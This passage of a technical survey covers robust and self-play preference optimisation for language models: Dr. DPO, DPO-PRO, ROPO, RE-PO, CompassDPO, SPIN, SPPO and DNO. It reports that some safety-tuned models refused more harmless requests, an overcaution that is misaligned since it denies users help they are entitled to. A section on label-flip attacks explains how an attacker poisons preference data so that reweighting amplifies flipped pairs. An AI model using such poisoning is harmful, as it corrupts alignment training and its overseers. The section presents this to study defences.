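The default is β' = 1. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the average σ(m), whereas DPO averages the negative logarithms. A single pair with a tiny σ(m) adds a large amount to DPO's average but hardly changes Dr. DPO's. The table gives the gradient weights before division by the batch average:

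| Margin m | DPO | β' = 2 | β' = 1 | β' = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.105 | 0.092 |

At β' = 1 the weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which is the same for m and −m. Outcome A of the worked pair, with a margin of 2, therefore gets a weight of 0.105 whether its label is right or swapped. At m = −3 the weight falls from 0.95 under DPO to 0.045 under Dr. DPO. Dividing by the batch average of σ(m) raises both Dr. DPO weights, typically by less than a factor of two.

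Dr. DPO reduces the influence of a pair with a given negative margin by the same amount whether its label is flipped or the pair is correct but hard to learn. A correct pair may be hard to learn because, for example, the better answer is blunt and the worse one fluent. Dr. DPO also gives no protection at the start of training, when every margin is 0, every w is 1, and the gradient is exactly DPO's. The reweighting begins to matter only after the model has learned something from the other pairs, so it relies on most labels being right.

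When the same pair has many labels, the loss also changes the margin the model converges to. For a flexible model trained on the whole dataset at once, a β' above 1 multiplies DPO's margin by β'/(β' − 1). In the earlier example, where random flips cut DPO's margin from 2.20 to 1.05, β' = 2 gives a margin of 2.09. This is close to the true margin only by luck, since the multiplier does not depend on the flip rate. At the default β' = 1, the margin grows without limit for any majority, even 51%, so the loss tolerates flips by treating every majority preference as certain.

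### The "worst-case" label

Dr. DPO optimises for the best-case distribution of pairs, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against worst-case pairs. Their objective maximises E[log σ(m)] over distributions near the dataset. This quantity is a log-likelihood, so the maximum selects the distribution the model fits best, whereas DRO would select the one it fits worst.

The paper's toy example has two pairs, with log σ(m) equal to −0.1 and −1.0, and the second has a flipped label. At β' = 0.1 their weights are about 2 and 0, so the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2. The paper calls these weights a worst-case distribution, but an adversary maximising the loss would double the weight of the second pair and raise the total to about 2.

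The same sign problem affects the theoretical guarantee that the loss on ideally ranked data cannot exceed the Dr. DPO loss by more than a sampling term. The proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which bounds the loss from below. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a low loss on correctly ranked data.

Dr. DPO may still help against flipped labels. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) defines a family of losses of the form (1/t) log E[e^(t·loss)]. A positive t gives outliers more weight, and the result approaches the maximum loss as t grows. A negative t gives outliers less weight, and Dr. DPO is the case t = −1/β'. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for negative t when some training examples are noisy outliers, which supports Dr. DPO better than the DRO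 argument does.

### DPO-PRO takes the worst case over each preference

DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), keeps DRO's adversary but treats the prompts and answers as reliable and only the preference between answers as uncertain. It needs an estimate q of the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second. The adversary may replace q with any p that satisfies (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q), a limit based on the chi-squared divergence, where a larger ρ allows a larger change.

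The expected loss is linear in p, so the adversary always goes as far as it can against the model's current ranking. If m is the margin of the first answer over the second, the worst case is

- p̂ = max{0, q − √(ρq(1 − q))} when m > 0
- p̂ = min{1, q + √(ρq(1 − q))} when m ≤ 0

and the loss is −p̂ log σ(m) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−m). This equals the ordinary loss on q plus a penalty of |p̂ − q| for each unit of margin in either direction.

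For q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, p̂ is 0.67 when m is positive, and the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.72. If q lies between about 0.35 and 0.65, the adversary can always push p̂ past one half, so the best margin is 0 and the model learns no preference from the pair. Dr. DPO at β' = 1 would instead push the model towards certainty on the same pair.

With a single yes-or-no label, q is 1 or 0, the square root is zero and p̂ equals q, so DPO-PRO is the same as standard DPO. It therefore has no advantage over standard DPO on a dataset with one label per pair unless someone first smooths the labels, as cDPO does. It becomes useful when q comes from several annotators, repeated queries to an AI judge or a reward model's scores.

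Kim and colleagues compared DPO, Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini. They treated a reward model's preferences as correct and mixed them with their opposites. With no mixing, GPT-4o-mini preferred Dr. DPO's answer to the dataset's chosen answer in 44.9% of cases, compared with 43.8% for DPO and 43.2% for the best DPO-PRO setting. With 30% mixing, the figures were 38.8%, 36.2% and 35.2%. DPO-PRO led only at 60% mixing, with 29.0% against 27.0% for DPO and 25.5% for Dr. DPO. At that level the training preferences favour the worse answer on average, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage.

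The comparison may also understate Dr. DPO. Kim and colleagues report a batch size of 2, and if Dr. DPO averaged over such batches, it would have down-weighted a flipped pair only when the other pair in the batch fitted better. In a second test, Llama-3-8B wrote reward functions for a maternal health phone programme. With 30% mixing, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO 45.0%. Without mixing, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO 55.0%. DPO-PRO's win rate was almost 29 points higher with corrupted training data, which makes the result hard to trust.

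### Results on helpful-harmless data

The main test of Dr. DPO used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, with up to 40% of the training labels flipped at random. Wu and colleagues trained for one pass through the data with β = 0.1 and β' = 1. They measured preference accuracy on test pairs, and win rate by having GPT-4 compare the models' replies with the dataset's chosen replies. They repeated the win-rate comparison at a temperature of 0.7. Each cell gives the result with no added flips, then with 40% of labels flipped.

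| | Preference accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate at temperature 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 / 55.2 | 54.4 / 49.0 | 48.3 / 48.5 |
| cDPO | 63.5 / 55.3 | 51.5 / 45.7 | 48.0 / 46.1 |
| rDPO | 64.4 / 57.1 | 52.2 / 53.5 | – |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 / 58.8 | 56.7 / 61.7 | 53.6 / 56.7 |

Dr. DPO's accuracy was 2.6 points higher than DPO's without added flips, 4.1 points higher at a flip rate of 30% and 3.6 points higher at 40%. Its accuracy still dropped by 7.4 points with added flips, so it only partly prevented the loss.

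The win rates are harder to believe. Dr. DPO's win rate was 5 points higher with 40% of the labels swapped than with none, and rDPO's also rose. In the repeat at temperature 0.7, DPO's win rate did not fall with the flips, although its accuracy had fallen by more than 8 points. The same models' win rates also differed by as much as 6 points between the two sets of comparisons. The figures have no error bars. With 250 test prompts, for example, chance alone would give a standard error of about 3 points. Dr. DPO beat DPO in all four comparisons, by 2 to 13 points, so it probably has some advantage, but the size is uncertain.

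Wu and colleagues attribute Dr. DPO's advantage on data without added flips to errors already in the data, but tuning could explain part of it. In another experiment, they replaced DPO's KL penalty with a different divergence and adjusted β. This version, without reweighting, reached a win rate of 58.5%, above Dr. DPO's 56.7%. They tried several settings for it but ran Dr. DPO at its default, so the comparison does not clearly favour either method.

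On Llama-2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons, rDPO 60.5% and DPO 59.1%.

### ROPO: suppress, then discard

Dr. DPO keeps every pair in training, even those it gives little weight, whereas ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, also removes some. ROPO starts from a loss that adds ασ(−m) to DPO's −log σ(m), with α = 14 in the main experiments. Minimising the average of σ(−m) is the same as maximising the average of σ(m), so over a full dataset the added term has the same optimum as Dr. DPO at β' = 1.

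They prove that random flips at any rate below one half leave this optimum unchanged, and that the optimum turns every majority preference into a certainty. They keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities may protect minority views. In the combined loss, a pair at m = −3 has about 0.39 of the maximum weight. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight levels off at about a quarter of the maximum, so a hard pair can still influence training.

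After each round of training, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, assuming that wrong labels produce high losses before the model has memorised them. In a test on Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B, 60% of the discarded pairs had flipped labels, compared with about 34% when pairs were ranked by DPO loss. For each discarded pair, ROPO samples new answers from the model and labels one of the original answers as better than a new one, which assumes that the original is better.

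With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 90.6% with no added flips to 82.7% with 40%, while ROPO's fell from 91.1% to 87.7%. At 40% flips, changing the loss added 3.7 points and filtering another 1.7, while the new samples lowered the win rate by 0.4, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component. Without added flips, the changed loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO.

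### RE-PO: estimating who is reliable

A dataset often records who supplied each label, and none of the methods above uses that. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator k a reliability η_k, the probability that the annotator's label is correct. Training alternates between guessing which labels are right and updating both the model and the reliabilities, a procedure known as expectation–maximisation. The probability that a given label is right is

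w = η_k σ(m) / [η_k σ(m) + (1 − η_k) σ(−m)]

The model then trains on −w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m), which is cDPO's loss with a separate flip rate for each label that changes during training. Each η_k moves towards the average w of annotator k's labels. If all the labels come from one source, RE-PO in effect estimates a single flip rate as it trains.

The gradient weight is w − σ(m), which is positive whenever η_k is above one half. A low w therefore shrinks the update from a wrong label but does not reverse it, although Cao and colleagues suggest that it does and that this moves the model towards the true preference. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, a pair at m = −3 has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.95 under DPO. The formula is the same as FA-DPO's, except that the flip rate depends on the annotator instead of on features of the pair.

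The procedure provably recovers the true reliabilities if the model's preference probabilities already match the true ones and each update uses the whole dataset. The first condition is strong, since training is meant to achieve it. In experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, adding RE-PO to DPO, IPO and two other losses generally raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by up to 7.0 points. It also helped on MultiPref, a dataset with several real annotators.

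### CompassDPO and a test at four flip rates

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, compare Dr. DPO with several alternatives at different flip rates. Once 30% of training is complete, their own method picks out the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins and mixes in the loss for the opposite label. The method assumes that by this point a strongly negative margin usually means a wrong label. It also lowers the highest 30% of losses in the batch part of the way towards a threshold. Without the delay, the method could do worse than DPO.

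The test used Pythia-2.8B and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each model's answer was safer than the dataset's chosen answer.

| Win rate (%) | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
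| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

Dr. DPO led DPO by 13 points with no added label flips and by 11 points with 30% added. If its advantage came mainly from handling flipped labels, the lead should have grown as flips increased. Either the original labels contain many errors, or the reweighting helps in some other way. It may, for example, favour whatever pattern most pairs share, which in safety data is often refusal. With Llama-3.2-3B, both Dr. DPO and CompassDPO refused harmless but difficult requests more often than DPO did, and Dr. DPO refused them most often.

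Liu and colleagues also tried discarding the high-loss pairs. This made the model slightly safer, but its scores for general knowledge and conversation fell and it refused more harmless requests. Some of the discarded pairs were evidently hard and useful, and Dr. DPO also gives less weight to pairs of this kind.

### Flips placed by an attacker

Methods that treat poor fit as a sign of error are vulnerable to deliberate tampering. An attacker can flip pairs that support one another, so the model fits them easily and their loss stays low. Dr. DPO would then give the flipped pairs extra weight.

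Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that does not use the loss. They study log-linear models, where each answer has fixed features and training adjusts only their weights. Let v be the difference between the two answers' features. The gradient for a pair is −βσ(−m)v, and flipping the label changes it to βσ(m)v. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) sum to 1, the flip always adds βv to the gradient, whatever the model has learned.

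The length of βv therefore measures how much harm a flip could do, and a defender can compute it before training without knowing which labels are wrong. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight. If the attacker flips at most K labels, the proof limits how far the attacked gradient can move from DPO's gradient on the full clean dataset.

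The defences were tested on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. The models were log-linear, built on features from a small text-embedding model, and were judged by their KL divergence from a model trained by DPO on clean labels, where lower is better. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, which removes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped.

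Trimming helped only slightly against an attack that steers the model towards a chosen target. All the methods compared included a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters, and the divergence was 0.130 without trimming and 0.118 with Trim-K. A defender expecting 30% of labels to be flipped must also discard 30% of the data, most of it correctly labelled if there is no attack. Across three datasets, the trimmed and penalised versions beat DPO when 20–30% of labels were flipped, but at lower rates the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

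## SPIN: training a model against its own earlier answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no preference labels, unlike the methods so far, which start from preference pairs and try to limit the damage from wrong labels. It uses only the prompts and example answers from SFT, and samples a rejected answer for each prompt from the model itself. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*.

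### One round of training

SPIN starts from an SFT model, π_0, and repeats three steps. Here π_t is the model after t rounds.

1. For each prompt x in the fine-tuning data, sample an answer y′ from π_t.
2. Pair it with the answer y already in the data, which Chen and colleagues take to be human-written. Treat y as the chosen answer and y′ as the rejected one.
3. Freeze π_t as the reference model and train a copy of it on the pairs. The result is π_(t+1).

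The loss for each pair is

**−log σ(β [log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x))])**

This is the DPO loss with y in place of y_w, y′ in place of y_l and π_t in place of π_ref. The expression inside σ is the margin m, so the gradient weight is again σ(−m). The label depends only on where an answer came from, so nobody has to compare the two answers.

Because the reference model moves, the KL penalty limits only the distance covered in one round, not the total distance from the SFT model.

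### The game between successive models

Chen and colleagues derive this loss without the Bradley–Terry model, from a game between two players. The main player is a function f that scores answers, chosen to give high scores to the data's answers and low scores to answers from π_t. The opponent is a language model chosen to maximise its average score under f, minus β times its KL divergence from π_t. This is the RLHF objective with f as the reward, so the best opponent has the same closed form: π_t(y|x) · e^(f(x, y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1.

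SPIN then restricts f to functions of the form β log(π/π_t), where π is a language model. Substituting this into the closed form cancels the exponential and the logarithm, leaving π. The model that defines the best scoring function is therefore also the best opponent, so one training run finds both. The next round can begin by copying that model.

In theory, the main player could use any convex loss that falls as the score gap grows. Chen and colleagues avoid a linear loss because it would push the scores of the model's own answers towards minus infinity. They choose the logistic loss, which makes SPIN look like DPO.

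### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that once π_t matches the distribution of the data's answers, it globally minimises the loss for every β. If the distributions differ, there is some β for which π_t does not minimise the loss, so training can still make progress. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the data's distribution.

The first half follows from symmetry. When the two distributions match, any two answers are equally likely to appear in either order, so each pair contributes −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) to the loss. This is lowest when the margin m is 0, and a margin of 0 on every pair means the model has not changed.

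The theorem also implies that a converged model's answers are, on average, only as good as those in the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed target limits performance. SFT has the same ideal endpoint, because its loss is also lowest when the model matches the data. SPIN's possible advantage is therefore a better route to that target when data and training are limited. Doing better than the data requires some signal of quality, such as a judge that ranks the model's own answers (as in SPPO) or known correct answers to check them against (as in iterative reasoning preference optimisation).

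### Two rounds with two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The answer is A in 80% of the data, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. In the first round, half of the pairs contain the same answer twice, so their margin is always 0 and they have no effect. A is chosen over B in 40% of pairs (0.8 × 0.5), and B over A in 10% (0.2 × 0.5). The best margin for A over B is therefore log(0.4/0.1) = log 4.

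The margin equals β times the change in the model's log-odds, where the log-odds is log(P(A)/P(B)). With β = 2, the first round raises the log-odds by (log 4)/2 = 0.69, which increases A's probability from 50% to 67%.

| | A's probability before | Pairs with A over B | Pairs with B over A | Best margin | A's probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.39 | 67% |
| Round 2 | 67% | 27% | 13% | 0.69 | 74% |
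| Once matched | 80% | 16% | 16% | 0 | 80% |

Each round multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the data's by 1 − 1/β. At β = 2 the gap halves, and at β = 1 it closes in one round. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the multiplier is −9. The first round would overshoot, making A about a million times as likely as B, and the second would overshoot in the other direction, so that the model almost always gave B.

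Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 for their first three rounds and 5 for the fourth. They trained for only two passes through the data per round, at a low learning rate, which presumably prevented such swings by keeping the model from getting near the minimum. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that SPIN steadily approaches the data's distribution, but the proof requires β to be at least 1.

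### When the model's own answer is better

The theorem covers only imitation, so to conclude that SPIN improves a model, we must also assume that the data's answers are better than the model's own. If A were the worse answer in the example, SPIN would still raise its probability from 50% towards 80%.

The assumption weakens as the model gets stronger. Li and colleagues point out that for many prompts the data's answer may be no better than the model's, or partly worse, although they do not measure how often. In noisy-label terms, these pairs are flipped. The flip rate rises each round as the model improves, reaching about one half when the two sources are equally good. The flips are concentrated on the prompts the model handles best, so they aren't random.

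Weak data causes the same problem from the start. Chen and colleagues largely avoided it because their "human" answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's Turbo models. A stronger model had in effect written the chosen answers, although they present SPIN as a way to improve a model without help from a stronger one.

Differences in style are a third case, because the loss rewards anything that separates the two sources. One of the sample prompts in the 2024 paper asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The answer in the training data says it has no access to the latest figures and spells the town "horsham". The SFT model wrote "Horsham". After one round of SPIN, the model opened with the same disclaimer and also wrote "horsham". After three rounds it still did both, but it went on to quote growth forecasts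 to a tenth of a per cent despite the disclaimer.

### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. They sampled 50,000 of the prompts and ran four rounds. From the second round on they also reused the previous round's samples, which doubled the number of pairs to 100,000. Generation and training took about 36 hours in total on eight GPUs.

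They measured the average score on six standard tests, including GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| | Six-test average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
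| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

The gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19, which is consistent with a method approaching a fixed target. Most of the improvement came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while MMLU fell slightly. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds.

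The DPO model started from the same SFT model and was trained on new pairs that GPT-4 had scored. SPIN overtook it in the second round without any new data. Running DPO after the fourth round of SPIN raised the average to 64.05, so the methods also work in sequence.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the rounds matter or only the amount of training. Extra passes over the first round's pairs soon stopped improving the model, and its score never reached the second round's. Fresh samples from the improved model therefore seem to help in a way that more training on the old pairs does not.

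The comparison with SFT now looks less reliable, because the SFT baseline in Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper was probably poor. They found that another pass of SFT lowered the average score, and GSM8K by about a point. But when Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, fine-tuned the Zephyr SFT model further on the full 200,000 examples, its GSM8K score rose from 25.85 to 42.25, which is higher than any round of SPIN scored from the same starting model in either paper.

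### Stability in later tests

Two papers that share some authors each reran SPIN for five rounds with 50,000 examples and evaluated it on ten tests. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used both Mistral-7B and the Zephyr SFT model. The scores below are averages over each paper's ten tests, and the two papers chose different tests.

| Rerun in | Starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
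|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPACE* | Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *SPACE* | Zephyr SFT | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | Zephyr SFT | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |

SPIN peaked in the third round every time and then declined. On Mistral-7B, which had not been through SFT, it gained less than a point at most. In the third rerun, SFT on the same 50,000 examples scored 40.65, about level with SPIN's final round, and SFT on all 200,000 scored 42.01. Both papers propose a rival to SPIN, which left little incentive to tune it carefully.

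They blame the decline on a loss that stops depending on the model. If the sampled answer is identical to the data's answer, the margin is 0 for every possible model, so the pair gives no training signal. But that doesn't make every model optimal once the model's distribution matches the data's. The samples still vary, and by the 2024 theorem the average loss is then lowest at the current model. Overfitting seems a likelier cause. Each prompt has one data answer and only one or two samples, so a large network can keep lowering the loss by memorising which answers came from the data.

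The gradients that Li and colleagues recorded are consistent with this. Under SPIN, the gradient's size began near 10,000 and soon fell to about 0.0001. If the weight σ(−m) accounts for the whole drop, the margins had reached about 19, far more than a real difference in quality would justify.

SPIN also suffers from likelihood displacement. In the *SPACE* tests, the log-ratio of the data's own answers fell during the first round. The margin grew only because the sampled answers fell faster, as in outcome B of the worked pair. SPACE, the method that paper proposes, scores the two answers separately:

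−log σ(log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x))) − log σ(−log(π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x)))

This loss is 0.127 in outcome A of the worked pair and 10.0 in outcome B, whereas the DPO loss is the same in both. SPACE's average rose in every round and ended at 52.43 on Mistral-7B and 49.00 on the Zephyr model.

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, drops the reference model and adds a third answer, y_0, sampled from the original model before any self-play:

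−log σ(log π(y|x) − log π(y′|x)) − 0.1 log σ(log π(y′|x) − log π(y_0|x))

The second term still gives the model something to learn when y and y′ become alike. Dropping the reference addresses another fault in SPIN. Wang and colleagues found that after SPIN's second round, nearly half the samples had a higher implied reward but a lower probability. T-SPIN reached 43.47 after five rounds, ahead of SFT trained on four times as much data.

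SPIN has little advantage over SFT on newer starting models. Li and colleagues compared the two on 50,000 UltraChat examples, using five random seeds and four tests of knowledge and common sense. After three rounds, SPIN averaged 64.8 against 64.9 for SFT on Qwen3-4B, 64.5 against 64.3 on Mistral-7B, and 73.4 against 73.3 on Qwen3-14B. SPIN scored higher than SFT on GSM8K, by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B.

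Li and colleagues' variant, SPIF, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss. It pulls β times the log-ratio towards 0.5 for the data's answers and −0.5 for the model's, which keeps the implied rewards bounded much as IPO does. SPIF beat SFT by 1.8 points on Qwen3-4B, but its average stopped improving after the third of six rounds. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a method that imitates fixed data cannot keep improving on its own.

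## SPPO: self-play with a preference judge

SPIN always treats the data's answer as the preferred one, so it needs no judge but cannot take a model beyond its data. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) uses a small second model to judge the model's own answers against one another. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, designed it for preferences that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent.

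### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the judges fall into three equal groups. One group ranks the answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Every judge is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons.

If every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score. The best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall, as equal scores predict. The fitted model therefore puts every pair at 50%, although one answer in each pair wins two thirds of the time.

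An uneven cycle causes a worse error. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. A has the most wins overall, so it gets the highest score, and a model that maximises the score always gives A, even though a model that always gave C would beat it 60% of the time.

SPPO replaces the score with a game. Two models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and each model tries to win as often as possible. The solution is the Nash equilibrium, a strategy that neither player can improve on alone:

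π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Because the game is symmetric, π* wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the even cycle, it gives each answer with probability 1/3. In the uneven cycle, it gives A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7, and every answer wins exactly half its comparisons against that mixture. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium model always gives that answer. The game contains no reference model, so its solution can be arbitrarily far from the starting model.

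### The multiplicative-weights update

To approach the equilibrium, Wu and colleagues use an algorithm that Freund and Schapire published for repeated games in 1999. Let w(y) be the probability that answer y beats an answer sampled from the current model, π_t. Each round multiplies the answer's probability by a factor that grows with w(y):

π_(t+1)(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · e^(w(y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the closed form behind DPO, with the win rate as the reward and the current model as the reference. Taking logarithms gives a target for each answer's log-ratio, w(y)/β − log Z(x). DPO would subtract one answer's equation from the other's to cancel Z(x). SPPO keeps the equations separate and replaces log Z(x) with the constant 1/(2β), which gives the loss

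**[log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − (w(y) − 1/2)/β]²**

An answer that wins half the time has a target of 0, so its probability should stay the same. One round has three steps:

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from π_t.
2. Have the judge estimate the probability that each answer beats each of the others. An answer's w is its average over all five, counting the comparison with itself as 1/2.
3. Keep the answers with the highest and lowest judge scores, and train on the squared loss. The result is π_(t+1).

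The constant is accurate when the judge's preferences are close to random, because all win rates are then close to 1/2. If the judge ranks the answers in a strict order, win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case log Z(x) is about 0.54/β at β = 1, close to the constant, but almost 1/β at β = 0.001, the value Wu and colleagues used. With this exact value in place of the constant, only the very best answers would have a positive target. Wu and colleagues defend the constant as a baseline, a number that can be subtracted from every reward without changing the average direction of training. That holds for answers sampled from the model being trained, but less clearly for the best and worst of five samples.

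### One round on the worked pair

Suppose the chosen answer in the worked pair has a win rate of 0.7 and the rejected answer has a win rate of 0.3. The chosen answer would have that rate if it beat each of the other four samples 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, the targets for their log-ratios are +2 and −2. The chosen answer's log-probability should therefore move from −50 to −48 and the rejected answer's from −60 to −62, which gives a margin of 0.4.

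Outcomes A and B, which have the same DPO loss, look very different under these targets:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratios, chosen and rejected | +2 and −18 | −10 and −30 |
| DPO loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| SPPO loss, chosen answer | 0 | 144 |
| SPPO loss, rejected answer | 256 | 784 |

SPPO penalises likelihood displacement directly, whereas DPO and IPO depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In outcome A, SPPO would leave the chosen answer's probability alone and raise the rejected answer's most of the way back up. If the judge gives only a yes-or-no label for the pair, the targets for β times the log-ratio become 1/2 and −1/2, the same as in SPIF.

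At β = 0.001, however, the targets for this pair are +200 and −200. The chosen answer's log-probability starts at −50 and cannot rise above 0, so it cannot reach its target. Instead, each training step pushes the answer's probability up with an almost constant force proportional to w − 1/2, and the learning rate and length of training determine how far the model moves. This fits Wu and colleagues' other interpretation of SPPO as a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that raises each sampled answer's probability in proportion to its reward. SPPO differs in that it samples answers once per round instead of at every step.

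### What the theorem covers

Wu and colleagues' proof that SPPO approaches the equilibrium applies to the average of all T rounds, a mixture that picks one of the T models at random for each answer. The mixture's distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof assumes that the network can represent each exact update and that β grows with √T.

The latest model may not converge. In the even cycle, suppose the current model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. C then wins 54% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 46%, so the update makes C more common. That makes B win more, and later A, so the model circles the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds at a very small β and evaluated the latest model, so the theorem does not apply to their results.

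### Results against repeated DPO and IPO

The main experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The judge was PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that compares two answers directly and can therefore represent cyclic preferences. Wu and colleagues split about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and used one per round. They ran DPO and IPO in the same way, with the same judge and a new reference model each round.

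They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's own answers. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to correct for the judge's preference for long answers, followed by the average answer length in characters. The starting model scored 17.1%, and its answers averaged 1,676 characters.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
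|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% (1,723) | 24.2% (2,028) | 22.3% (2,189) |
| IPO | 23.8% (1,693) | 21.1% (2,660) | 20.1% (2,760) |
| SPPO | 24.8% (1,855) | 26.9% (2,019) | 28.5% (2,163) |

SPPO led in every round and was the only method that kept improving. DPO's GSM8K score also fell from 41.9 to 32.3 in its third round, while SPPO ended at 42.7. On MT-Bench, SPPO finished at 7.59, barely above the starting model's 7.51, and DPO finished at 7.09.

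The DPO baseline may have been weak. Snorkel, a public model trained with three rounds of DPO using the same starting model and judge, scored 7.58 on MT-Bench and had a length-corrected win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval. Without the length correction, its win rate was 30.2% and SPPO's was 31.0%, a difference well within the sampling error for 805 prompts.

It is also unclear how much the estimated win rates contribute. When Wu and colleagues estimated them from only the best and worst of the five answers, the third round reached 28.3%, almost the same as with all five. SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%, but Wu and colleagues did not run DPO or IPO on that model.

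### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset and colleagues, in *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), start from the same update but keep DPO's pairwise form. For two answers with win rates w_1 and w_2, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) sets the target probability that the first is better to σ(w_1 − w_2) and trains on

−σ(w_1 − w_2) log σ(m) − σ(w_2 − w_1) log σ(−m)

where m is the margin relative to π_t. The loss has the same form as conservative DPO's, with a label that varies from pair to pair, and it is lowest at m = w_1 − w_2. For win rates of 0.7 and 0.3 the best margin is 0.4, as in SPPO, but DNO does not fix either log-ratio separately.

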